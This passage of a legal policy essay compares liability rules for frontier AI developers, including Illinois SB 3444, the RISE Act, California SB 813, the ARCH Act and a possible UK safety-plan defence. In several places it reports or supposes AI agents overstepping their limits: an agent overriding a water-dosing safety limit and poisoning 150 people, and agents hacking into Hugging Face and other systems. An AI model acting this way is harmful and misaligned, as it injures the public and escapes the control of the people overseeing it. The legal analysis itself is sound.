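A court might have rejected a plan that was an obvious sham, since the bill required protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" risk. But it did not require the tests to be good or the safeguards to be sufficient, whereas SB 1047 required a plan whose protections would satisfy the duty of reasonable care. The developer could also have redacted its plan to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information.

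The developer had to follow the plan only "prior to the release" of the model. If it had promised to monitor users but stopped the day after release, it would have kept its immunity unless a court found it had been reckless.

The transparency report had to name the model, summarise the results of the developer's assessments and describe what the developer had done about any risks. A developer could have reported alarming results, released the model anyway and still met this condition, although the report would then have helped victims prove recklessness.

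### Exemptions and substitutes

A developer would not have needed new documents for a model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference, in capabilities or in the risk of critical harm, from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way. It makes sense not to demand a new report for every small update, but the exemption did not require the developer to check for differences it had not foreseen. Suppose an update meant to make a model faster also made it stop refusing some dangerous requests. If the developer had no reason to expect this, it would have kept its immunity without publishing anything new.

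A developer that already had a substantially similar plan could also have qualified in either of two other ways. It could have accepted as binding the EU's safety and security rules for AI models, set out in a code of practice under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed the code in 2025. Or it could have entered an agreement that gave a US federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation, and let the government release information about evaluations of models that were already public. OpenAI had asked for something similar in California, in a letter to Governor Newsom from its chief global affairs officer (Lehane, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, 2025).

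The EU option required a developer only to agree to the rules, without proving that it had followed them. The bill was also carelessly drafted. A developer that used either option would have been "deemed to have complied" with the whole subsection that created the immunity, including its exception for intentional and reckless harm. A developer could therefore have argued that signing the EU code protected it even if it had been reckless, though a court would probably have rejected this argument.

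Developers could also have qualified for immunity by complying with another state's similar framework. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish and follow a plan, so they could have gained immunity in Illinois with almost no extra work, and the public would have learned little new.

Finally, the Act would have stopped applying if the federal government had introduced overlapping requirements. Its immunity would then have ended too, unless Congress had created its own, and the bill did not specify what would happen to claims over earlier harm. One possible source of such requirements is the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that appeared in June 2026. Under the draft, licensed private organisations would audit large frontier AI developers twice a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

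### What the 150 poisoned people could recover

Suppose the water company in the earlier example is in Illinois and SB 3444 is in force. The agent overrides the safety limit without human involvement, and a person who recklessly did the same would have committed a crime. The developer's plan covers all seven topics, and the developer ran the one test it had promised. The results contained a clear sign of the fault, but an engineer mistook it for a glitch in the testing software. Nobody repeated the test, although a reasonable developer would have. The transparency report lists the test as passed.

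The developer was negligent but probably not reckless, because nobody there knew about the fault. SB 3444 did not define recklessness, but the definitions in the Illinois criminal code and English law both require awareness of the risk.

The 150 people would therefore recover nothing from the developer. If their claims averaged $200,000 each, they would lose $30 million in total. If the agent had seriously injured only 99 people, they could have recovered their full $19.8 million, because the developer's protection starts at 100 serious injuries.

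The victims could still sue the water company, because the immunity covers only the company that trained the model. But they would normally have to show that the water company was also at fault. If it had chosen and supervised the agent with reasonable care, a negligence claim against it would fail, and the victims would bear the whole loss even if they had proved that the developer's carelessness injured them.

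They would have a much stronger claim if a manager had recognised the fault and released the model anyway to meet a launch date, since that would probably be reckless. They could also sue for ordinary negligence if the developer had skipped the promised test, because it would have failed to follow its plan. The invented plan in the table contains few promises that a developer could break.

The immunity would have offered little protection abroad, since people injured in England could normally still have sued under English law.

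### OpenAI's support and its change of mind

OpenAI endorsed SB 3444 in the spring of 2026. According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), the company said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use AI. It also hoped that state laws would inform a national framework.

This is a better argument for publishing safety plans than for immunity. Fear of lawsuits can keep useful products off the market, but SB 3444 would not have helped a developer sued by one patient over bad medical advice. A stronger argument for protecting developers from the largest claims is that one disaster could bankrupt any of them, and insurers might refuse to cover it. But a cap on damages combined with a compensation fund would also solve that problem while still paying victims something. Congress took this approach to nuclear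 power in 1957, limiting the industry's liability and providing public money for victims.

Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". He exaggerated, because victims could still have sued over reckless conduct and over any harm below the threshold. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required plans for public safety and child protection, set up a system for reporting incidents, and made developers liable if their models killed or injured a child or caused the child severe emotional distress.

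Two law professors also criticised SB 3444. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that the defendant's state of mind typically does not matter when a company engages in highly dangerous activities. American courts impose strict liability for activities such as blasting, although it is not settled whether releasing an AI model would qualify. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for "a very weak requirement". His criticism seems right, especially as SB 53 already imposed most of the Illinois bill's requirements on large developers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time", according to Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026).

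In May, OpenAI withdrew its support for the immunity. In written testimony to the Illinois Senate, quoted by Miller, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". The newsletter Transformer reported the change in *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* and suggested that the company had noticed a shift in the politics of AI regulation.

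SB 3444 made little progress. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) shows that it went to a group of senators working on AI and social media in February, and that its committee deadline moved from March to April. BillTrack50 (2026) records that it returned to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May without passing either chamber. Unless legislators revive it, it will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) describes as a landmark bill, and which OpenAI and Anthropic supported.

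### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the federal *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act) in June 2025. It covers AI that licensed professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and engineers, use in their work for clients. A developer would be immune from civil claims over its AI's errors if it published two documents before deployment and kept them up to date.

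The first document is a model card, which describes the training data, tests, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. The second is a model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including hidden prompts and the guidance for people who rate its answers during training. The developer would also have to explain the model's known limitations and failures clearly to the professionals who use it.

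These conditions are stricter than those in SB 3444. The model card must be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers. The developer may redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must give a written reason each time. It must also update its documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering an important new type of failure, although it would lose the immunity for missing that deadline only if the delay caused the harm.

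A developer can accurately describe an unsafe product. Suppose a model sometimes miscalculates drug doses for children, and a reasonable developer would have fixed the problem before release. If the developer disclosed the problem, it would be immune unless a court found the release reckless.

The Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) denies that the RISE Act creates "blanket immunity", on the grounds that professionals would remain responsible for their advice. Under a similar rule in American law, a prescription drug manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. However, that rule mainly concerns warnings and does not normally excuse a badly designed drug. The RISE Act would protect a developer even if a careful doctor could not have spotted the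 model's mistake. The patient would then receive nothing from either, because the doctor would not be negligent and the developer would be immune.

The RISE Act has no minimum number of victims, so it could apply to a disaster as well as to an injury to a single patient. If an engineer used a model's faulty calculation to design a bridge for a city, and the bridge collapsed and killed 120 people, the families could not sue the model's developer, even though none of them had hired the engineer. The bill would not cover the attack on the crowd, because the attacker was not a professional serving a client. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th)* lists the bill as still in the Senate Commerce Committee, where it was sent the day Lummis introduced it.

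### California's SB 813

SB 3444 and the RISE Act do not require anyone outside the company to decide whether its model is safe enough. SB 813, by California state senator Jerry McNerney, originally gave that decision to private certifiers. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the state's Attorney General would have chosen the certifiers, and they would have checked whether developers exercised "heightened care" and followed best practice.

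In the March 2025 version, certification at the time of the injury was a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional. This was wider than the immunity in SB 3444 because it had no minimum number of victims, covered reckless companies, and protected deployers as well as developers. The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer.

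Supporters, including a group of academics and civil society experts, argued that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies, and that independent experts could keep standards up to date. Certification has an advantage over disclosure, since a competent certifier would have rejected the invented plan that satisfied SB 3444.

The committee objected mainly to the immunity itself, because a developer with a certified model would have little financial reason to keep looking for new dangers. It also feared that certifiers would compete for developers' business by lowering their standards. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. The Attorney General could have removed a certifier if, for example, a model it had certified caused significant harm, but could not have changed the certifier's plan for certifying models. Certifiers would also have audited their own independence from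 the industry.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of claimants' lawyers, argued that courts can already consider good standards when deciding whether a company was careful, so victims would most need their right to sue when the standards were bad. This is the best argument against the original bill. A developer could reply that it needs to know before release whether it has done enough, and that it can't know this if all it has is evidence that a jury may later reject. Immunity would provide that certainty, but victims would bear the losses from the certifier's mistakes.

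Trade groups opposed the bill too, despite the protection it offered. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear, and TechNet wanted California to build on established standards bodies.

#### From a complete defence to a piece of evidence

In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, which left deployers without protection. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the same presumption in the May version of the bill. Claimants could have rebutted it with contrary evidence that the court accepted, so it would have made little difference to a negligence claim supported by a credible expert witness.

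By January 2026, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer listed the presumption among the bill's provisions. TechNet now objected that the framework lacked "clear incentives", a fair description of a voluntary scheme with no legal reward.

Newsom signed the final version of California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", and no developer has to hire one. These organisations can charge developers market rates, but a developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the claim. SB 1047 would have treated safety plans in almost the same way.

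| Bill | Who certifies the model | What is protected | What defeats the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | Nobody | The developer, from liability for critical harm | Intent, recklessness, or failing to meet the conditions on documents |
| RISE Act | Nobody | The developer, from liability for errors in professional use | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, missing documents, or a late update that causes the harm |
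| SB 813, March 2025 | A private body chosen by the Attorney General | Developers and deployers, from claims for injury and property damage | Intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, after the April 2025 amendments | The same | The developer, through a presumption of due care | Contrary evidence that the court accepts |
| SB 813 as enacted | Nobody, though a developer may choose an audit | Nothing | Not applicable |

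### The burden of proof

The original SB 813 made certification an affirmative defence, so a defendant would have had to prove that the model was certified. The amended version required claimants to prove carelessness, as the final law does.

Neither SB 3444 nor the RISE Act specifies who must prove that the conditions for immunity are met. In Van Meter v Darien Park District (2003), the Illinois Supreme Court held that public bodies must prove the statutory immunity they claim. By the same reasoning, a developer relying on SB 3444 would probably have had to prove that it published its plan and report, and that it followed the plan before release. Courts would probably also expect a developer relying on the RISE Act to prove that it had met the Act's publication requirements.

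It is less clear who would have to prove recklessness. Both bills grant immunity only if the developer was not reckless, which suggests that the developer would have to disprove it, but a judge might expect victims to prove such a serious accusation. Suppose the engineer in the water example had recognised the fault and emailed a manager, who released the model the next day, and the evidence was evenly balanced on whether the manager had read the email. The 150 people could still sue the developer for negligence if it had to disprove recklessness, but they would recover nothing from it if the burden of proof was theirs.

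## A strict liability bill with no reasonable-care defence

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for American state legislatures, Tsalidis' *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. Under the bill, a frontier AI developer whose model caused a catastrophe would have to pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Under SB 3444, by contrast, a careless developer could have escaped liability for a disaster by publishing a safety plan.

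### What counts as catastrophic harm

The bill would apply if a model caused any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of anything else whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economy, health or safety
- more than $1 billion of property damage

To meet the thresholds for deaths and injuries, claimants could count the harm from a single event or add up the harm from all of one developer's models over 12 months.

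The attack on the crowd, which killed 300 people, would qualify whatever weapon the attacker used. The 150 people injured by the overdosed water would have a weaker claim than under a threshold of 100 serious injuries, because they would have to argue that the overdose significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. That would be easier to argue if a whole city had lost its water for a week than if engineers had corrected the dosing within an hour.

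The 12-month count makes the bill broader than its title suggests. If a popular chatbot gave bad medical advice and 100 users died as a result in separate incidents over a year, their families could all sue without proving fault, although few people would call any one of those deaths a catastrophe. The first family to lose someone might have to wait months to learn whether it needed to prove fault.

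### Liability without fault

The bill declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is "an abnormally dangerous activity". The American rule of strict liability for such activities grew partly out of Rylands v Fletcher. Without the declaration, a judge would usually consider six factors from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. They include the size of the risk, whether reasonable care can remove it, how common the activity is, and its value to the community. FLI's findings address all of these except value to the community, which would probably be developers' best argument.

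Under the bill, the victims of the attack on the crowd would not have to prove a duty of care, carelessness or a defect, which would otherwise be the hardest part of their claim. They would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, and the bill does not define how large a part the model must have played.

Under the bill, the developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. Under the UKJT's analysis, however, a developer might escape liability if nobody could have foreseen that kind of act.

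The bill contains no defence of reasonable care and no development risks defence. Following a safety plan, however good, would not help a developer in court. The bill also does not cap damages or require developers to buy insurance. The state's Attorney General can separately seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, but that limit does not apply to harm involving critical infrastructure.

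The bill is more lenient on open-weight models than on hosted ones. A developer that releases weights is liable only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm in the following five years. Hosted models have no such limits, so a developer could argue that it is less exposed to liability when it gives up control of a model than when it keeps it. It is not clear that FLI intended this, and a court might apply the general rule to both kinds of model.

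### Who pays along the supply chain

FLI objects that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies that can't properly test or repair the model. The ARCH Act would void any promise by another business to cover a frontier AI developer's liability under the Act, so OpenAI could not use its indemnity to make the water company pay. The Act would also override contract terms that cap damages, require arbitration or choose another jurisdiction's law.

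Only frontier AI developers would be liable under the Act. If two of them had contributed to the same model, victims could recover full damages from either, and the developers would then divide the cost according to how far each had caused the harm. Independent deployers, application developers, cloud providers and users would be exempt from the Act but still liable under ordinary law, so the 150 people could still sue the water company for negligence.

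FLI has also published a more conventional bill, Tsalidis' *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026). It would treat frontier models as products and list factors for deciding whether a model is defective.

### The case for strict liability

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims face "an impossible burden" if they must prove negligence or a defect, because the important decisions happen inside a few companies. "Impossible" is too strong, since OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in contained a good deal of evidence against OpenAI, although the company chose what to include. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) also criticises many AI companies for not being open enough about their safety measures and tests.

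Strict liability would solve most of the problem caused by the shortage of evidence, but so would a rule like section 58 of the Highways Act, which makes the defendant prove that it took care. The shortage is therefore a good reason to move the burden of proof to the defendant, but not to abolish the reasonable-care defence.

FLI also argues that frontier AI, like blasting or storing explosives, remains dangerous even with safeguards. Its heading for this argument, that "we can't trust" the most powerful companies to take reasonable care, is a different point. Negligence law already makes companies pay for failing to take reasonable care if victims can prove their case, whereas strict liability matters most when the developer was careful. If a careful developer's model kills 300 people, either the developer or the bereaved must bear the loss. It seems fairer for the developer to bear it,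 since it chose to take the risk and earned money from it.

Strict liability also affects how much risky activity a company takes on, as the economist Steven Shavell argued in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A court in a negligence case can ask whether a driver was going too fast, but rarely whether the journey was worth making.

Suppose a developer takes every reasonable precaution, but releasing its new model still carries a 1 per cent chance of a £10 billion disaster, so the expected damage is £100 million. The developer expects a profit of £60 million before paying any damages. It releases the model under negligence, because a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing. Under strict liability it expects to lose £40 million and withholds the model, assuming it could pay the full £10 billion.

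#### Weil's argument for larger damages

A large enough disaster would cost more than any developer could pay or any insurer would cover, so the prospect of paying compensation is a weak reason to prevent it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes that when a model causes a smaller accident that could have been far worse, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the uninsurable risk the developer took. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

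Suppose a flaw carries a one-in-a-million chance of a £1 trillion catastrophe, an average cost of £1 million per release. Suppose it also has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident like the overdose, with £30 million in damages. To charge the developer for the larger risk, a court would have to add £100 million to the £30 million, because only one in every hundred such releases would lead to an accident for which it could award damages.

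If the chance of catastrophe were one in 10,000, the extra award would be £10 billion. Experts could easily disagree by that much, and the court would have no record of past catastrophes to help it decide between them. The larger award would also face constitutional problems in the United States, where the Supreme Court indicated in State Farm v Campbell (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be lawful. English courts, which rarely allow exemplary damages, could not normally make either award. Weil's reasoning is sound, but it depends on a probability that nobody can currently estimate well. The ARCH Act does not adopt his proposal.

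### Objections and replies

Strict liability could keep useful models off the market. In the £10 billion example, suppose users would gain £200 million more from the model than they paid for it. Releasing the model would produce £260 million of benefits at an average cost of £100 million, but the developer would withhold it because it would receive only £60 million of those benefits. Ramakrishnan discusses the importance of such "externalized benefits" in a *Yale Journal on Regulation* article comparing negligence and strict liability for foundation models.

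FLI could reply that the developer should charge more, or that the government should subsidise models whose wider benefits justify the risk. Both are hard to do if the benefits go to people who never buy the product. A reasonable-care defence would let the careful developer release the model. But it would also let the developer release it if users gained only £10 million, and the release would therefore do more harm than good on average.

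Smaller companies might also leave the market because they could not insure against unlimited liability, which would leave the richest developers with less competition. The ARCH Act partly avoids this by covering only companies whose training runs exceed 10^26 calculations, a figure each legislature can change. Arguably, a company also shouldn't impose a risk on strangers if it could not pay for the consequences. A reasonable-care defence would help a small developer only if it could afford the tests and records needed to prove its care. A cap on liability or shared insurance would help small developers more.

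Developers would also object to paying for harm that a criminal chose to cause. There is some precedent for this kind of liability. In Yukon Equipment v Fireman's Fund (1978), thieves broke into an explosives store near Anchorage and blew it up to hide the theft. The Alaska Supreme Court held the companies responsible for the explosives strictly liable for damage to nearby buildings, partly because the thieves' actions were foreseeable. But those companies stored explosives as a business, whereas most of what a general-purpose model does is harmless. A reasonable-care defence answers the objection well, because the developer would pay if it had ignored obvious precautions but not if a determined attacker had got past good ones.

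Strict liability still rewards good safety work, because careful developers should have fewer disasters. This mostly answers the last objection, which is that safety work goes unrewarded because careful and careless developers pay the same after a disaster. If a £5 million test reduces the chance of the £10 billion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, it saves the developer £10 million on average. The developer has a reason to run the test even if no court would ever have learned that the test was possible.

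Still, nobody sees the saving in a normal year, and a manager under pressure to launch may care more about the £5 million. A reasonable-care defence offers a more definite benefit, but mainly for precautions that the developer can show to a judge. The defence could therefore lead a company to spend money on paperwork when finding faults would be a better use of it.

### The September 2026 proposal in the US Senate

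On 29 September 2026, after the hacking incidents, the Republican senator Josh Hawley announced a narrower plan. He promoted it at a Senate hearing the next day, and on 1 October he and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced it as the AI Agent Accountability Act. LaCasse writes in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they planned to introduce the bill, but Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they already had.

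Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, describes Hawley as seeking strict liability, but the proposal appears to depend on fault. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. 葉 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes a test closer to negligence. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack. On either account, evidence of good safeguards would help a developer, but under the ARCH Act it would not.

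The proposal would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must currently prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. No employee told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that reports of the incident would read like a criminal indictment if they described the agents as employees. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that, after several incidents, developers can no longer claim not to know what their agents can do.

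According to LaCasse, Ohm suggested that Congress go further by letting victims sue developers and deployers under the hacking law, and by imposing strict liability for deaths and serious injuries connected with AI cyber incidents. The hacking law already defines a victim's loss to include the cost of responding to an attack and restoring data. If the new claims used that definition, a hacked American company could recover those expenses, which an English court would probably not award to the company in Manchester.

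Liability has wider political support than this bill does. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers existing liability law to new rules, though legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough. Several Republicans at the hearing were more concerned about falling behind China. In the House of Representatives, Democrat Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

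Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes separate talks about a duty of care. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. They would then have to justify their precautions to the government before an accident rather than to victims afterwards.

### The Nuclear Installations Act 1965

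The UK already imposes liability without fault on one industry that could cause a catastrophe. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, the operator of a licensed nuclear site must compensate people if nuclear material there injures them or damages their property. The Act combines strict liability with several other rules because insurers would not cover an unlimited risk and victims could not have worked out which of many suppliers was to blame.

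| | Nuclear Installations Act | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| Does the victim have to prove fault? | No | No |
| Who is liable? | The site's operator, and generally nobody else | Frontier AI developers; others only under ordinary law |
| Main defence | Armed conflict | None |
| Cap on damages | For a standard site, €700 million from 2022, rising in annual steps to €1.2 billion | None |
| Compulsory insurance or other financial cover | Yes | No |
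| Harm above the cap | Government pays as far as Parliament allows | Not applicable |

Liability without fault could be applied to AI, but it would not solve every problem of proof. In Reay and Hope v British Nuclear Fuels (1993), two families claimed that the fathers' exposure to radiation at the Sellafield nuclear site had caused cancer in their children. They did not have to prove carelessness, but they lost because the judge was not satisfied that the radiation had caused the cancers. Victims of an AI accident might have similar difficulty proving causation if several models had been involved.

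The rule that only the operator is liable fits AI less well. A nuclear operator controls both the reactor and how its staff use it, while a frontier AI developer and a deployer usually control different parts of the risk. If only the developer were liable, a water company that carelessly ignored its agent's alarms would pay nothing. The ARCH Act's approach is better because it gives victims one obvious defendant without exempting everyone else from liability.

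A cap would make insurance easier to find. A cap at the nuclear figure of €1.2 billion, or roughly £1 billion, would cover the £575 million that the victims of the attack on the crowd might claim. After a £10 billion disaster, however, the developer would pay only about a tenth, and taxpayers or victims would bear the rest. The cap would therefore weaken the developer's incentive to prevent the disasters that concern Weil. Parliament could reduce that problem by setting the cap well above the nuclear figure and removing it for reckless companies.

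Compulsory insurance is probably the most useful part of the nuclear regime to copy, because it would make money available to victims even if the developer became insolvent. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer's safety work and charge more for bad practice. But a faulty model could harm thousands of customers on the same day, whereas an accident at one reactor does not normally cause accidents at others. Insurers also have little history from which to price AI risks, while British insurers have pooled nuclear risks since the 1950s.

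The nuclear system also has a regulator that can refuse or revoke a site's licence, so reactor safety does not rely on fear of damages. Frontier AI developers need no such licence in the UK. If Parliament copied the cap and the insurance but not the licensing, an insurer might be the only outsider who could make a developer change a dangerous plan before release.

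## How a safety-plan defence could be written into UK law

In 2026, two parliamentary committees asked for new legislation on AI, and both thought that people harmed by AI had too little chance of redress. But in December the business secretary rejected a law on frontier AI, so Parliament is unlikely to change developers' liability soon. If it did, a defence based on a safety plan could help either victims or developers, depending on its wording and on which rule it replaced.

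### What the committees and the Budget proposed

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) objects that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to prevent harm. The committee called for an AI bill and a new regulator. According to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (2026), its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers as well as deployers. The government had two months to reply, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

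If a liability clause made OpenAI pay the 150 people injured by the overdosed water but did not change its contracts, OpenAI could try to recover the money from the water company under the indemnity in its contract. A clause that also voided such indemnities, as the ARCH Act would, should protect the water company in an English court, but an arbitrator in San Francisco might not apply it.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee suggested in November that five approaches may be necessary, including "a statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm". Read literally, this is stricter than a duty to take reasonable care, because a developer whose model injured someone would breach it even if the developer had been careful. Parliament often softens such duties with words like "so far as is reasonably practicable". It would also have to decide whether victims could sue over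 a breach. English courts do not assume that they can, so if the statute left this unclear, developers might be fined without victims being compensated.

Neither committee's summary mentions a defence based on a safety plan.

The October Budget dealt with liability more directly, but only for cyber breaches. According to Martin, the government has not decided which department will run the 2027 consultation, or whether it wants civil liability, legal duties on suppliers, or both. One likely option is to extend the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, which sets basic security requirements for consumer smart devices. That might do little for the hacked company in Manchester. A rule about insecure products could make the company's software supplier pay for the weakness the agent exploited, while the agent's developer paid nothing.

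### The government's position

Ministers sounded more open to legislation in the autumn. In September the AI minister wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go. In October, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the government tabled a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

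On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law to slow or regulate frontier AI. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. He feared that Britain could lose access to the newest models under such a law. Officials also worry that the UK's AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it is "not as easy" as passing a law.

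His argument is strongest against licensing and compulsory testing, which a developer can avoid by not selling in the UK. It is weaker against a liability clause, since a developer that withdrew its chatbot from the UK could still be liable under English law if one of its AI agents disabled a hospital in Leeds. But a developer might well delay a British launch if the clause were much harsher than the law elsewhere. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

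### ControlAI's draft bill

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would give developers' own commitments much less weight. The bill would make it a crime to develop an AI system that could seriously damage national security by overcoming the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A company accused of developing such a system intentionally could not rely on the defence that it had followed a voluntary code or its own safety commitments.

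For recklessness, the draft would instead have ministers prescribe precautions, and a relevant breach of them would establish recklessness "in the absence of evidence to the contrary". The court would also have to consider whether any further precautions were adequate and whether the developer had failed to act on warnings or test results. A safety plan could therefore help a developer accused of recklessness, but mainly where it went beyond the prescribed precautions.

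### The rule that the clause replaces

A civil defence could start from the rule that a frontier AI developer is liable for critical harm caused by its model unless the developer proves that it had a reasonable safety plan and followed it.

The table compares a reasonable-care defence of this kind with the two rules it might replace. The comparison is for a case in which the model injured the claimants and the only dispute is whether the developer took reasonable care.

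| What the evidence shows | Ordinary negligence | Reasonable-care defence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer probably took care | Developer wins | Developer wins | Victims win |
| Evenly balanced | Developer wins | Victims win | Victims win |
| The developer was probably careless | Victims win | Victims win | Victims win |

If the clause replaced negligence, victims would also be compensated when the evidence is evenly balanced. Developers that can prove they took care would not have to pay, as they would under strict liability. Suppose ten accidents each cause £30 million of harm. The developer was probably careful in three, probably careless in three, and the evidence is balanced in four. Developers would pay £90 million under negligence, £210 million under the clause and £300 million under strict liability.

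Victims would also benefit if the clause replaced negligence, because the clause itself would make the developer liable. The people injured in the attack on the crowd would no longer have to persuade a court that the developer owed strangers a duty of care.

Who benefits from the clause could therefore depend on when Parliament passes it. People injured by a hosted model today probably have to prove negligence, so the clause would improve their position. If Parliament first adopted the Law Commission's proposals, the same people could sue under the Consumer Protection Act without proving fault. If the clause then replaced the Act for critical harm, victims of a catastrophe would be worse off than victims of a small accident.

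Parliament could avoid this by adding that the clause does not affect any other claim. Injured people would then use the Consumer Protection Act where they could, and the safety-plan defence would matter mostly for losses outside it, such as damage to a factory. Developers would gain very little from that and would probably lobby against it.

### Which harms count

Parliament could borrow the definition of an emergency in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which is partly based on whether an event threatens serious damage to human welfare. The definition covers loss of life, illness, damage to property and disruption to supplies of money, food, water or energy. It has no minimum number of victims, so a judge would have some freedom to decide whether an accident was serious enough, but neither side could be certain of the decision in advance.

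A numerical threshold for harm is clearer but more arbitrary. Suppose the clause replaces negligence only when at least 100 people are seriously injured. An accident seriously injures 99 people, who sue, and doctors find a hundredth case a year later. If the clause counts only the injuries known when the claim starts, the 99 must prove carelessness, and they lose if the evidence is evenly balanced. If it also counts injuries that appear later, they win on the same evidence.

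It might be better to have no threshold for deaths and serious injuries. The main reason for making a developer prove that it took reasonable care is that it holds the evidence, and it does so whether one person dies or a hundred. Parliament might still prefer a threshold so that it could try the rule on a few cases first. If the clause replaced strict liability, a high threshold would also help victims, because developers could not use the new defence against most claims.

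Parliament would need to decide separately whether to cover financial loss. The 2025 hack of Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, according to Martin, and much of that came from halted production. If an AI agent caused a similar shutdown without damaging anything, its developer would not be liable under a clause limited to property damage. A clause that covered lost production would let the carmaker sue, but it could also let thousands of suppliers and local businesses sue. Parliament could limit claims to the company whose systems the agent entered.

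The word "caused" would also create difficulty when a criminal uses a model. After the attack on the crowd, the developer would argue that the attacker alone caused the deaths. That argument would have a reasonable chance of succeeding if the clause used only the word "caused", but a much lower chance if it added "or materially enabled", as SB 1047 did.

### Who must prove care

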